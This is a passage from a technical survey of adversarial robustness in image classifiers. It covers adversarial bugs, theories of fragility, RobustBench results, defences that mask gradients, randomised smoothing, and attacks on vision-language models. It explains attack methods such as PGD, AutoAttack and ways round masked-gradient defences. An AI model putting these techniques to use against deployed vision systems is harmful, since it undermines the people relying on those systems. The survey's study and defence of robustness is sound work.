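Ilyas and colleagues acknowledged that Preetum Nakkiran had made adversarial examples that did not transfer, and that a new network trained on them learned nothing useful. Crawford and colleagues call such examples "adversarial bugs", meaning flaws specific to one set of weights, and measured how common they are.

To tell the two kinds apart, they trained four more copies of the attacked network from different random starting weights and averaged the copies' answers. They measured how far an attack moved this average and divided that by the average's typical difference between natural pictures of the two classes. A score of 1 means the attack changed the copies' answers as much as swapping in a real picture of the target class would, and a score near 0 means their answers hardly changed. The table shows the share of successful attacks on CIFAR-10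 that scored below 0.1.

| Budget (L-infinity) | Ordinary network | Adversarially trained network |
|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 64.3% | not listed |
| 3/255 | 39.6% | not listed |
| 5/255 | 14.5% | 42.8% |
| 8/255 | 0.2% | 36.6% |
| 16/255 | not listed | 24.5% |
| 32/255 | not listed | 3.5% |

With a very small budget, most successful attacks on the ordinary network exploited bugs. At 8/255, nearly all used features that the copies shared. An attack with a larger budget tends to find the shared features even if the bugs remain. In the adversarially trained network, over a third of successful attacks at 8/255 still exploited bugs.

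Small changes to an image also easily disrupt bugs. Crawford and colleagues made adversarial examples designed not to fool the copies. After small random crops, rotations, flips and colour changes, the network returned to the original label for 85.7% of these examples, whereas ordinary adversarial examples kept the attacker's label 95.1% of the time. A network trained on the non-transferring examples scored between 7.8% and 11.3% on real test pictures, about the same as guessing.

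The two kinds respond to different training methods. Sharpness-aware minimisation looks for weights at which the loss stays low even if the weights change slightly. It raised accuracy at 1/255 from 66.5% to 79.1% and cut the share of bugs from 64.3% to 27.8%. But the change needed to manipulate shared features still averaged about 3/255, compared with about 13/255 under adversarial training.

The score measures transfer, so it can't rule out that a bug uses a useful pattern in the data that one network learned and its four copies missed. Crawford and colleagues expect a continuous range between the two kinds. Still, the result casts doubt on whether removing non-robust features would be enough for full robustness.

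### What the training method contributes

Most architectures are vulnerable even before training, and their vulnerability grows with the square root of the number of inputs. *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* traces this growth to the random starting weights. Designers choose these weights to keep signals about equally strong from layer to layer, so a unit with n inputs gets weights of size about 1/√n. An attack that makes the contributions through all n weights add together has an effect proportional to n/√n = √n.

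In the same paper's experiments, this growth persisted after both ordinary and adversarial training. It disappeared only when the researchers penalised large pixel gradients more strongly. Training past the point where the loss stopped falling gained a little accuracy but made the network much more fragile. Gradients were also far larger on test pictures than on training pictures, which suggests that a network partly reverts to its initial behaviour away from its training pictures.

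#### A preference for fragile solutions

Ordinary training can also produce a fragile network when a robust one would fit the data equally well. *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks* (Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir, 2022) proves this for two-layer networks that sort examples into two classes, but only for small training sets and only for robustness on the training examples. *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias* (Frei, Vardi and colleagues, 2023) extends the result to new examples and large training sets when the data form well-separated clusters.

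Suppose, for example, that 100 clusters in 10,000 dimensions have centres of length 100, all at right angles to each other, and that half the clusters belong to each class. A network can classify them by giving each cluster its own unit, which switches on only for that cluster. In Frei and colleagues' construction, an attacker then has to move an example an L2 distance of about 50 to switch its unit off. A network can also classify them by adding up evidence from the directions of all 100 centres. An attacker can then flip the answer by shifting the example by 1 in each direction, a total L2 distance of only 10.

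Networks trained by gradient descent behave like the second classifier. With a standard loss and very small steps, once the network fits all its training examples, its weights approach a solution to the problem of keeping the weights as small as possible while giving every example a score of at least 1 on the correct side. (Strictly, they approach a point that meets the conditions for a solution but may not be the best one.) Frei and colleagues proved that every such network classifies new examples well but remains sensitive to all the cluster directions. With k clusters in d dimensions, a change of order √(d/k) is enough to fool it, whereas the robust network withstands changes of order √d. Bubeck and Sellke's law implies that a network may need to be large to be robust, but here even a very wide one fails because training doesn't find the robust weights.

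The same perturbation, apart from its sign, fools the network on nearly every example. It depends only on the cluster centres, so it also fools every other network that this kind of training can produce. The theorem therefore shows that adversarial examples can transfer between networks even when the data contain no non-robust clue of the kind Tsipras and colleagues used. If the clusters are tight, a classifier that copies the label of the nearest training example is both accurate and robust on the same data, so the vulnerability in this case comes from the training method.

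Photographs don't form clusters at right angles, and modern networks have many more than two layers. Vardi and colleagues found in experiments that their perturbation still worked on training sets much larger than the theorem allows, which suggests the effect extends beyond the cases the proof covers. But nobody has shown how much of image classifiers' fragility comes from this effect.

#### Feature compression

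Gao, Lu and colleagues (2024) argue in *Feature Compression Is the Root Cause of Adversarial Fragility* that networks are fragile because they use only a small part of the difference between classes. Suppose there are 3,072 random points in 3,072 dimensions, each with its own label. A classifier that picks the nearest point withstands any change shorter than about 39. A linear network that gives each point a score of 1 for its own label and 0 for the others can base each label's score only on the one direction that the other 3,071 points don't cover. Each point has a length of about 55, but its component in that direction is typically only about 1, so a change of length 2 or so is enough to switch the label.

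For deep networks, they compare two routes to the same change in score. One goes straight from a picture to the nearest picture of another class, and the other, which an attacker takes, follows the gradient. If the gradient is nearly perpendicular to the straight route, the attacker's route is much shorter. This describes fragility accurately but doesn't explain why training produces such gradients.

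The evidence from photographs is very limited. Gao and colleagues tested one ImageNet network on four pairs of dog pictures, each with one English springer and one Afghan hound. Successful attacks had L2 lengths between 6% and 8% of half the distance between the two pictures, and the theory predicted between 3% and 8%. The title's claim to have found "the root cause" goes well beyond this evidence. They more usefully suggest that a non-robust feature may be one part of a robust one. If so, a robust classifier needs to combine that part with the others instead of discarding it, which fits what Crawford and colleagues found when they retrained on robustified pictures.

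### Perceptual manifolds

Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, study all possible pictures that a network assigns to a class, such as "cat", with probability above 0.9, whereas all the work so far starts from photographs or simple mathematical data. They call this set the network's perceptual manifold for that class. They argue that for ordinary networks it fills so much of the space of pictures that every picture is close to it.

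To sample the set, they start from a picture whose values are each drawn at random between 0 and 1. They then follow the gradient as in PGD, but to raise the probability of "cat" and with no limit on the total change. As soon as the probability passes 0.9, they save the picture and start again from new random values. For CIFAR-10 they collected up to a million pictures per class.

They measured the set's dimension in two ways. The first, the participation ratio, uses the variances λ₁, λ₂, … of the samples along their principal directions:

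(sum of all λ)² / (sum of all λ²).

If the samples vary equally in k directions and not at all in the others, the ratio is k. The second method compares each sample's distance to its nearest neighbour with its distance to the second nearest. In a space with many dimensions, these two distances are almost equal. This method needs an enormous number of samples when the dimension is high, so it gives only a lower bound.

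| Network and pictures | Values per picture | Participation ratio of the network's samples | Participation ratio of photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network, CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | about 3,060 | about 10 |
| Most robust networks, CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | about 250 | about 10 |
| CLIP, "a photo of a cat", small pictures | 3,072 | 2,650 | 10 |
| CLIP, full-size pictures | 150,528 | over 135,000 | about 20 |
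| Ordinary network, ImageNet | 150,528 | over 130,000 | about 20 |

The neighbour method gave at least 500 for the ordinary CIFAR-10 network, about 150 for the most robust ones, and 20 to 24 for photographs. The effect also occurs in CLIP, which was trained to match pictures with captions rather than with a fixed list of labels. The pictures CLIP matched with a string of random letters were as widely spread as those it matched with "a photo of a bedroom", and both sets looked like static.

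Across 18 CIFAR-10 networks, the more robust ones had lower-dimensional sets, although nobody had trained them for low dimension. ImageNet networks showed the same trend. Salvatore and colleagues also correctly predicted that random static would be farther from the lower-dimensional sets. The squared L2 distance the sampler travelled from static rose from near zero for the ordinary network to about 600 for the most robust ones. Distances from photographs followed the same pattern but were slightly shorter.

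A few of the samples began to look like their class. People can recognise a horse, a dog and a deer in samples from one of the most robust networks, where those classes had ratios of 140, 133 and 80. A less robust network, which still withstood attacks on 43% of test pictures, had ratios between 1,397 and 3,016, and all its samples looked like noise. Even in the most robust networks, the samples' main directions of variation were hardly closer to those of photographs than random directions would be.

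#### The ellipsoid model

To connect dimension with fragility, Salvatore and colleagues replaced the perceptual manifold with a d-dimensional ellipsoid placed at random in a space of D dimensions. They calculated the average squared distance from a random picture to the ellipsoid as approximately

(D − d)/6 + (√(d/6) − R)²,

where R is the root-mean-square radius and the second term is zero if R is larger than √(d/6). Each dimension that the ellipsoid lacks adds 1/6 to the squared distance, because the picture can't get any closer in that direction. With D = 3,072, a low-dimensional ellipsoid is at a squared distance of about 500, nearly the same as another random picture.

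For a full-dimensional ellipsoid, Salvatore and colleagues give a squared distance of about 50. With the radii they used, which range from 6 to 30, the formula gives about 11. Both figures are far below 500, but they are still larger than the squared distance of at most 3 that an attacker can cover with the usual budget of 8/255. The model therefore shows that dimension can greatly affect distance, but it does not account for attacks as small as real ones.

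#### What the dimension measures

Strictly speaking, the perceptual manifold has the same dimension for every network, robust or fragile. If a network's output changes continuously and it gives a picture a probability of 0.95 for "cat", then it also gives more than 0.9 to every picture in some small ball around that picture. The ball has all 3,072 dimensions, so the manifold does too. The ellipsoid's missing dimensions therefore have no exact counterpart in a real network.

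The participation ratio measures how evenly the samples are spread across directions. Suppose a set of photographs has a participation ratio of 10 and its pixel values have a standard deviation of 0.25. Adding faint static with a standard deviation of 0.1 makes the set full-dimensional but raises the ratio only to about 13.

The spread depends heavily on the sampler. A million images of pure static, with no network involved, would have a participation ratio of about 3,063 at CIFAR-10 size and about 131,000 at ImageNet size, almost exactly the published figures for the two ordinary networks. (The second figure is well below the 150,528 dimensions of an ImageNet image because a million samples are too few to show that the spread is even.) The sampler starts from static and stops as soon as it succeeds, so its samples from an ordinary network are still essentially static. With a robust network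 it has to move much farther and makes similar changes each time, which lowers the ratio. The dimension and the distance are therefore not independent confirmations of the theory, since both largely reflect how far the sampler had to move.

It is still striking that a tiny change to almost any picture of static makes an ordinary network classify it as a cat, when people see no cat in it. But this is close to the original observation about adversarial examples, except that it starts from static instead of photographs.

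The threshold may also exaggerate the trend. When they label a test photograph correctly, ordinary CIFAR-10 networks often give that label a probability of 0.95 or more, while robust networks typically give it 0.6 to 0.7. The sampler therefore has to go farther to reach a threshold of 0.9 on a robust network. Many photographs that the robust network labels correctly aren't in its perceptual manifold. CLIP's threshold has a similar problem. It requires a similarity of 0.6 between picture and caption, but real photographs score about 0.3 with simple captions, and static scores about 0.25. An attacker only has to make a wrong label score highest, whatever the network's confidence.

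The comparison with people is uneven too. Salvatore and colleagues compare everything a network would accept with the photographs someone happened to collect, but people would also accept drawings, odd colours and cats in strange surroundings. Shrinking ImageNet photographs of cats to 112 by 112 pixels and surrounding each with fresh static to fill a 224-by-224 picture would raise the participation ratio from about 20 to about 500, yet people would still see the cats. The set of pictures that people would call a cat is surely much smaller than an ordinary network's, but nobody has measured its dimension, and the figures of 10 to 20 are too low.

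#### Does a high dimension cause fragility?

The correlation across networks doesn't show that a lower dimension causes robustness, because adversarial training might lower the dimension and raise robustness separately, or robustness might lower the dimension. Salvatore and colleagues suggest that robustness requires lowering the dimension, but the model of Tsipras and colleagues contains a counterexample. Its robust classifier uses only the first number in each example, so the other 3,072 can take any values without affecting its output. The classifier's perceptual manifold is as widely spread as an ordinary network's, yet the classifier keeps 95% accuracy under every L-infinity change smaller than 1.

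The link may still hold for image networks, because a network that relies on many faint patterns will easily detect them in both static and photographs. Researchers could test for a causal effect by training networks to have a lower participation ratio without using adversarial examples in training. If dimension is the cause, these networks should also become more robust around photographs. If they only learn to be less confident about static, small changes to a photograph will fool them as easily as before.

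## How robust training has made image classifiers

Adversarial training has made image classifiers much less fragile. On CIFAR-10, at the usual perturbation budget of 8/255, an ordinary network with 94.78% clean accuracy has a robust accuracy of zero. On RobustBench, the network that Mądry and colleagues trained in 2017 scores 44.04%, and the best one published by 2023 scores 71.07%. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues reached 73.71% in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024). Wu, Song and colleagues reported 74.97% in *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (2025), using a transformer, a network that compares every patch of an image with all the others.

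| Year | Network or training data | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| – | Ordinary training | 94.78% | 0.0% |
| 2017 | Mądry and colleagues | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| 2019 | Extra unlabelled pictures | 89.69% | 59.53% |
| 2020 | Larger network, extra pictures | 91.10% | 65.87% |
| 2021 | 100 million generated pictures | 88.74% | 66.10% |
| 2023 | 50 million generated pictures | 93.27% | 71.07% |
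| 2024 | Bartoldson and colleagues | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| 2025 | Wu and colleagues | 95.76% | 74.97% |

Robust accuracy rose by 22 points between 2017 and 2020 and by nine in the next five years. The leaderboard has hardly changed since 2024. The latest CIFAR-10 entries Bunzel collected for a July 2026 survey are from 2024, and *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) still ranks Bartoldson and colleagues' network first.

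Clean accuracy has risen along with robust accuracy, so most of the accuracy that early robust networks lost on unaltered pictures was an avoidable loss. The transformer is more accurate on clean pictures than the leaderboard's own undefended network, but still well below the best ordinary classifiers, which reach 99.5%. Bunzel compared each robust network with an ordinary one of the same or a similar design and found the robust ones less accurate by an average of 7.6 points on CIFAR-10 and 8.5 on ImageNet.

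Robust accuracy on ImageNet has recently risen more. At a budget of 4/255, the previous best network had 59.6% robust and 78.9% clean accuracy. In *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) reached 71.0% robust and 83.9% clean accuracy with a network of a billion weights, trained on over a billion captioned web images. To reduce the computation, they did most of the training on shrunken images with weak attacks of one or two steps, then briefly used full-size images and three-step attacks. The final network still took about 12 times as much computation as the previous best. The leaderboard doesn't reflect this result, as the top ImageNet entry in Bunzel's survey has 62.12% robust and 78.80% clean accuracy.

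### What more data has bought

Schmidt and colleagues suspected in 2018 that CIFAR-10's 50,000 training pictures were too few for robustness, and later results support them. Wu and colleagues trained one transformer design on different mixtures of real pictures and pictures from a diffusion model, which generates them by gradually removing noise. With only real pictures, the network had 77.2% clean accuracy and 56.9% accuracy under a 40-step PGD attack. When nine in ten pictures were generated, these figures rose to 94.4% and 73.8%. Much of the gain under attack came from the network classifying more unattacked pictures correctly, since the share of those pictures that it still classified correctly under attack rose only from about 74% to 78%.

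The diffusion model had learned from CIFAR-10 and supplied no new photographs, so its generated images must help a network extract more from the existing ones. The original 50,000 photographs evidently contain more information about robust classification than adversarial training extracts from them directly, which weakens the explanation that there is simply too little data.

Bartoldson and colleagues measured how far this can go. They trained convolutional networks with 6 million to 316 million weights on 5 million to 100 million generated pictures, using generators of different quality. They then fitted a scaling law, a formula that predicts the loss from the size of the network and the training set. For a perfect generator it is

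L = A/N^α + B/D^β + E,

where N is the number of weights, D is the number of training pictures, and the other letters are constants fitted to the results. The first two terms shrink towards zero as the network and the training set grow, but E stays. With a worse generator, E is larger and extra pictures are worth less.

The law implied that the number of weights and the amount of training data should grow at about the same rate, and that the previous record-holder was too large for the amount of data it was trained on. A network with 79 million weights, trained with the same amount of compute, reached 71.59%, compared with 70.69% for the previous record-holder, which had 267 million weights.

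The law also predicts that robust accuracy will level off near 90%, even with a perfect generator and unlimited computing. Bartoldson and colleagues estimated that reaching that level would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, compared with a little over 10²¹ for their own record, and would keep 25,000 of the best chips of the time running for some 3,000 years.

I wouldn't put much weight on the exact figures, because they are extrapolated across nine orders of magnitude from networks that reached at most 74%. The extrapolation also covers only one family of networks and one training method, and a better method would follow a different curve. The experiments do show that this approach has steeply diminishing returns on CIFAR-10.

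On ImageNet, Wang and colleagues found that robust accuracy kept rising with more computing and did not level off. As they increased computing 77-fold, accuracy under a 20-step attack rose from 52.5% to 68.2%, or about eight points for each tenfold increase. Most of that gain came with more varied training images. Finally tripling the network's size, from 304 million weights to about a billion, added only 1.2 points.

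### What people see in the attacked pictures

A ceiling below 100% could mean that the method is flawed, or that some attacked pictures no longer match their labels. To find out, Bartoldson and colleagues looked at the 2,629 test pictures that their best network misclassified under AutoAttack. Three members of the team labelled the attacked versions and then the originals, and GPT-4 also labelled the attacked versions.

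The three people classified 64% of the attacked pictures correctly on average, 25 points lower than for the originals. If they had also classified correctly every attacked picture that the network got right, their accuracy on the whole attacked test set would be 90.46%, close to the ceiling that the scaling law predicts.

The researchers called an attacked picture valid if at least two of the four labellers gave the original label, or if one labeller gave it with high confidence. By this rule, 727 pictures were invalid. In 39% of these, the network and most of the labellers made the same mistake, because the attack had produced a recognisable animal or vehicle of the wrong class. Most of the others no longer showed anything clearly.

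The benchmark counts some answers as errors when they aren't meaningfully wrong, such as when a network answers "cat" for a picture in which people also see a cat. Without these invalid pictures, the network's robust accuracy is 79.49% instead of 73.71%, compared with an estimated 96.46% for people. The invalid pictures account for a little over a quarter of the network's failures, and people can still recognise the pictures in the other 1,902.

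This is a small study with labellers who knew its purpose, and the network got about 630 of the 2,629 pictures wrong even without an attack. The 90% figure also doesn't measure human robustness, because the attacks targeted the network and not the people. But *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (2025) reports the same effect with a different kind of network, where attacks within 8/255 quite often changed what people saw as well. So some changes of 8/255 to pictures of 32 by 32 pixels do alter the label a person would give. This undermines one argument for the separation of classes, which assumed that no change of that size does.

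In *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025), people could tell over 80% of the time that someone had altered a picture by 8/255, the standard budget. Changes of this size are therefore perceptible, even where the object stays recognisable.

Despite the shared mistakes, robust networks agreed with people less often than people agreed with each other in a test by Reznik and colleagues. They generated pictures on which two robust ImageNet networks confidently disagreed, one choosing "lion" and the other "race car", for instance, and asked 60 people to choose between the two labels. Each of the four networks used to make the pictures matched people's choices about half the time, largely because exactly one of the two networks agrees with the person on every picture. The results for 17 other robust networks, which had no part in making the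 pictures, are more informative. Those networks agreed with people 67.3% of the time, while people agreed with each other 81.3% of the time.

### Defences that hide the gradient

Many defences have looked more robust than they were because they interfered with the attack without making the label more stable. For example, a defence might round every pixel value to one of 16 levels before passing the image to the network. A tiny change usually leaves the rounded values the same, so the gradient is zero and PGD stalls, as it does on overconfident networks. But a change of 8/255 can still push most values to a neighbouring level, and the network is as sensitive to that as before. Researchers call this a masked gradient, and Durgule credits Athalye and colleagues with showing how it produces false claims of robustness.

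An attacker can get around masked gradients by running the network unchanged but calculating the gradient as if the rounding step were smooth, or by using an attack that needs no gradients. If a gradient-free attack succeeds more often than a white-box attack, the gradients are probably masked, since the white-box attacker has more information and should do at least as well. *Auto-ART* (2026), a testing program, makes this comparison automatically before it measures robustness.

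Four of the 98 defended CIFAR-10 networks on RobustBench have less than 2% accuracy under AutoAttack, and one of them has 0%. Another defence, which passes on only the strongest signals in each layer, had 18.50% accuracy under AutoAttack. A gradient-free attack with 30 restarts, combined with a gradient-based one, reduced its accuracy to 7.40%.

The problem still affects the highest-ranked networks. A method called MeanSparse suppresses small variations in the internal signals of a trained robust network. It appeared to raise the robust accuracy of Bartoldson and colleagues' network from 73.71% to 75.28%. When testers calculated the gradient through a smooth substitute for the added step, the figure fell to 73.10%, lower than without the method. For another CIFAR-10 network, an apparent gain from 71.07% to 72.08% became a fall to 68.94%. The same thing happened on the leaderboard for CIFAR-100,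 a similar dataset with 100 classes. Bunzel's survey nevertheless lists the 75.28% network as the most robust.

### Guarantees from random noise

Randomised smoothing gives certified robustness, a guarantee that no change within a stated budget alters the label. Attacks cannot provide this guarantee because they can only show that a classifier fails. The method can use any classifier. As *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing* (2025) explains, it repeatedly adds fresh Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to the image and records the classifier's label each time. The smoothed classifier returns the most frequent label.

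If p₁ is a lower bound on the probability of that label and p₂ is an upper bound on the probability of the runner-up, then no change with an L2 length below

R = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂))

can alter the answer. *Position* (2025) gives this formula, in which Φ⁻¹ is again the inverse of the normal distribution function. Suppose σ is 0.5 and the classifier answers "dog" for 90% of the noisy copies. No other label can then have a probability above 0.1. Since Φ⁻¹(0.9) is 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(0.1) is −1.28, the radius is 0.25 × 2.56 = 0.64, which is more than the usual L2 budget of 0.5 for CIFAR-10.

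A small shift of the picture moves the whole cloud of noisy copies only slightly. In the worst case, the 10% of copies not labelled "dog" all lie beyond a flat boundary, directly in the path of the shift. That boundary is 1.28 standard deviations, or 0.64, from the centre of the cloud, and "dog" keeps its majority until the centre reaches it.

In practice we have to estimate p₁ from samples, which limits the radius. If 100,000 noisy copies of an image all get the same label, we can be 99.9% confident that p₁ is at least 0.99993, and with σ = 0.5 the radius is about 1.9. That is just enough to cover every L-infinity change of 8/255 on CIFAR-10, since the L2 length of such a change is at most 1.74. On ImageNet, a change of 4/255 can have an L2 length of 6.09, and covering it with the same noise would require a p₁ too close to 1 to establish with any feasible number of samples. More noise increases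 the radius but makes the objects harder to recognise.

Certified accuracy is the share of test pictures that a classifier labels correctly with a certified radius of at least the stated size. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) gives figures for CIFAR-10 in the L1 norm, which adds up the sizes of all the changes to pixel values. The best earlier method in its comparison certifies 69.8% of pictures at a radius of 0.5 and 29.2% at a radius of 3, which is enough to turn one black pixel white. The paper reports 86.1% and 81.0% for its new method, which is nearly ten times as fast. These figures are less reliable than the earlier ones because the new method replaces most of the sampling with a calculation that treats the network as linear near each picture. If the network isn't close to linear there, the probabilities may be wrong, and the guarantee would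 then fail.

Robustness can also be certified for the L-infinity norm, but with a large loss of accuracy. RobustBench lists a small network from 2020 with a clean accuracy of only 44.73% and a proven robust accuracy of 32.24% at 8/255. Attacks reduce its accuracy to 32.64%, so its true robust accuracy lies between 32.24% and 32.64%.

A smoothed classifier passes an image through a feed-forward network many times and takes a vote. The passes could run in parallel, so the classifier needs no feedback. Feed-forward classifiers with proven robustness therefore already exist, though the proofs cover only small changes and a limited share of images.

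### Robustness to other kinds of change

A network trained against one norm gains some protection against others. Wang and colleagues took ImageNet networks trained only on L-infinity changes of up to 4/255 and attacked them with L2 changes of up to 2 and L1 changes of up to 75. The L1 budget is enough to turn 25 black pixels white.

| Network | Clean | L-infinity | L2 | L1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
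| Swin-B | 76.2% | 56.2% | 47.9% | 23.9% |
| ConvNeXt-L, modified | 78.2% | 59.4% | 56.2% | 33.8% |
| Largest network of Wang and colleagues | 83.9% | 71.0% | 70.4% | 46.7% |

Larger-scale training improved robustness to all three attacks, including the two that the networks had not been trained against. The L1 attack remained the most damaging. It can concentrate its budget on a few pixels, whereas L-infinity training only trains a network against small changes to each pixel.

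The protection largely disappears when the attacker may change a few pixels completely. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026) tested a CIFAR-10 network trained on L2 changes against attacks on 20 of its 1,024 pixels. The network kept roughly 6% to 14% accuracy, depending on the attack. This doesn't contradict the network's L2 results, because turning a single black pixel white is a change of L2 length 1.73, more than three times the usual budget. But a high score on one leaderboard is little evidence of robustness to attacks that the leaderboard's rules exclude.

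### Vision-language models

Most models in wide use today aren't trained on adversarial examples. Many are vision-language models, which answer questions about images in words, and they were trained on far more data than any network on RobustBench. If scale alone produced robustness, they should be hard to fool.

Evidence from 2025 and 2026 indicates that multimodal large language models are not robust without adversarial training. *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) found that attacks on the image reduced the performance of models without robust training to near zero. Adversarial training of the vision component on a very large set of images and captions made models robust, but size alone did not. *Double Visual Defense* (2025) also produced robust models by using attacked images both to train the vision component and to teach the whole model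 to follow instructions.

Fox, Buchanan and Papadopoulos (2025), in *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models*, used PGD to attack two open models, LLaVA-1.5 and Llama 3.2 Vision. Both became less accurate at answering questions about pictures. Llama's accuracy fell less, although it was the less accurate model before the attack, so higher accuracy on unaltered pictures didn't bring greater robustness.

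According to *Beyond Accuracy* (2025), AutoAttack leaves nearly all models without adversarial training below 10% accuracy. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) compared 36 vision models trained on up to 22 billion images. Ten times as much data reduced the success rate of attacks by about 3.2%, and a model ten times as large reduced it by about 13.4%. These attacks were easier to withstand than standard ones because they didn't search for the worst change within a set size limit.

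Defences that need less computation than robust training may help against weaker attackers. The 2026 study of multi-modal models found that randomly transforming each picture before the model processes it made undefended models about as resistant to black-box attacks as robust ones. However, an attacker who knows about the transformations can look for a change to the picture that still fools the model after most of them, and attackers have often defeated defences based on randomness this way.

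Another possible approach is to give a model more computing time to answer. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) found that this can improve answers about clean images without improving answers about attacked ones. But the extra time helped substantially with attacked images when training, such as adversarial training, had already prepared the model to use it.

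## Evidence from rotated, degraded and physically printed images

A perturbation budget limits how an attacker may change stored pixel values, but images also vary with camera angle, movement, focus and fog. These changes raise two questions, which are whether classifiers fail under them when nobody is attacking, and whether an attacker's pattern still works after someone prints it and photographs it from across a street. A good result on one question is little evidence of a good result on the other.

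### Small rotations and shifts

*Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness* (Engstrom, Tran and colleagues, 2017) limited an attacker to rotating an image by up to 30 degrees and shifting it by up to about a tenth of its width. The researchers tried all 775 combinations of 31 angles and five shifts along each axis, and counted an image as misclassified if any combination produced a wrong label. The table gives the share of images labelled correctly.

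| Pictures and training | Unaltered | One random turn and shift | Worst of 775 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ordinary | 99% | 94% | 26% |
| CIFAR-10, ordinary | 93% | 61% | 3% |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial training (L-infinity) | 80% | 58% | 6% |
| ImageNet, ordinary | 76% | 63% | 31% |

The last column is a harsh test. A classifier with an independent 1% chance of error on each combination would fail on more than 99.9% of pictures. The middle column is closer to what an ordinary user would meet, and even there a random turn reduced the CIFAR-10 network's accuracy by about a third.

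Gradients were of little use to this attacker because the loss rises and falls many times as the image rotates, so a search that follows the slope gets stuck. Exhaustive search is easy, though, because the attacker chooses only three numbers: the rotation angle and the horizontal and vertical shifts. Engstrom and colleagues trained on the worst of ten random rotations and shifts of each image, which raised worst-case accuracy to about 70% on CIFAR-10 and a little over 50% on ImageNet. Adversarial training on pixel changes hardly helped.

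### One-pixel shifts

Azulay and Weiss (2018), in *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?*, found that shifting an image by one pixel changed a network's top label in up to about 30% of cases. This is odd because convolution seems like it should prevent such errors. A network applies the same filters across the whole image, so shifting the image should only shift the filters' responses. If the network then added up each filter's responses, the totals would not change.

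Networks save computation by discarding the filter responses at most positions as they process an image. Suppose a filter's responses along one row are 0, 0, 4, 0, 0, 0 and the network keeps every second value, starting with the first, which leaves 0, 4, 0. If the picture moves one pixel to the right, the responses become 0, 0, 0, 4, 0, 0, and the network keeps only 0, 0, 0, losing the feature.

Blurring before discarding prevents this. If each value becomes half of itself plus a quarter of each neighbour, the first row turns into 0, 1, 2, 1, 0, 0, and the network keeps 0, 2, 0. The shifted row turns into 0, 0, 1, 2, 1, 0, and the network keeps 0, 1, 1. The total is 2 both times. This is an instance of the sampling theorem from signal processing, which requires at least two samples for each cycle of the finest detail in a signal. Networks that subsample without blurring first can violate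 this requirement.

InceptionResnetV2, one of the networks Azulay and Weiss examined, keeps only every sixtieth position in each direction in its deep layers. Its architecture therefore guarantees an unchanged answer only when the image shifts by multiples of 60 pixels both horizontally and vertically, which is one in 3,600 possible shifts.

Training could in principle teach a network to ignore shifts, even though its architecture doesn't guarantee this. But photographers tend to center the object, and Azulay and Weiss found that networks trained on shifted copies had learned to ignore shifts only for pictures much like those in the training set. Blurring didn't fully solve the problem either, partly because a network sets negative values to zero after each layer, which creates new sharp edges.

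By 2024 there were two candidate solutions, scale and more careful signal processing, and *Lost in Translation* (2024) tested both. The signal-processing network is proven to keep its answer under cyclic shifts, where pixels that leave one edge reappear at the opposite one. The proof doesn't apply to a moving camera, which brings new pixels into view. DINOv2, a large model trained on unlabelled pictures, was the most accurate in the comparison, but it kept its answer on fewer than 63% of pictures when an adversary chose the one-pixel shift.

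These errors occur because the network discards positions, not because it lacks feedback. A feed-forward network that kept every position and summed the responses at the end would give exactly the same output for a shifted image, apart from edge effects, but its deepest layers would have to compute up to 3,600 times as many positions.

### Unusual poses

Turning an object in three dimensions shows the camera new surfaces, so a network can't recognise it simply by ignoring the change. For *Strike (with) a Pose*, Alcorn and colleagues used a renderer, a program that draws a scene from any viewpoint, to vary the position and rotation of 3D models of familiar objects. Networks readily recognised these objects in their usual poses, but across the full range of poses they misclassified them 97% of the time.

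The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) treats this search as a separate kind of attack, in which the adversary may choose any pose, however large the change. This freedom makes the 97% figure less surprising, because most random poses are ones no photographer would choose.

Of the poses that one ImageNet network misclassified, a second network also misclassified 99.9% and a third 99.4%. These transfer rates are only slightly higher than unrelated errors would produce if networks get about 97% of all poses wrong. The 75.5% that fooled YOLOv3, an object detector trained on other photographs, is hard to interpret for the same reason. Alcorn and colleagues also retrained a network on the difficult poses. It learned to recognise the objects used in training, but it still failed on most poses of new objects from the same classes.

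*A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses* (Ollikka, Abbas and colleagues, 2024) found that people are excellent at this task. Six kinds of vision network, including transformers, did poorly, as did the vision-language models GPT-4 and Claude 3.5. Gemini 1.5 was the exception and did very well. It produces its answer word by word, so it is not a plain one-pass classifier, but its success shows that training on existing kinds of data can be enough to do the task well. People lost their advantage when they saw the pictures only briefly, which suggests that they need extra processing time to recognise an object in an unusual pose.

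### Noise, blur and weather

Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) introduced ImageNet-C, the standard test for degraded images, in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*. It applies 15 corruptions, at five levels of severity each, to the ImageNet test photographs. The corruptions include noise, blur, snow, fog and heavy compression. For each corruption, they add up a network's error rates over the five levels and divide by the same sum for AlexNet, an influential network from 2012. The network's score is the average of these ratios over the 15 corruptions.

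ResNet-50, a much better network from 2015, scored about 77% on this measure, so it made roughly a quarter fewer errors than AlexNet on corrupted pictures. But it also made far fewer errors on clean pictures. To isolate the effect of corruption, Hendrycks and Dietterich subtracted each network's clean error rate before dividing. ResNet-50 then scored about 105%, which means that corruption added slightly more errors to its results than to AlexNet's, even though ResNet-50 was more accurate overall.

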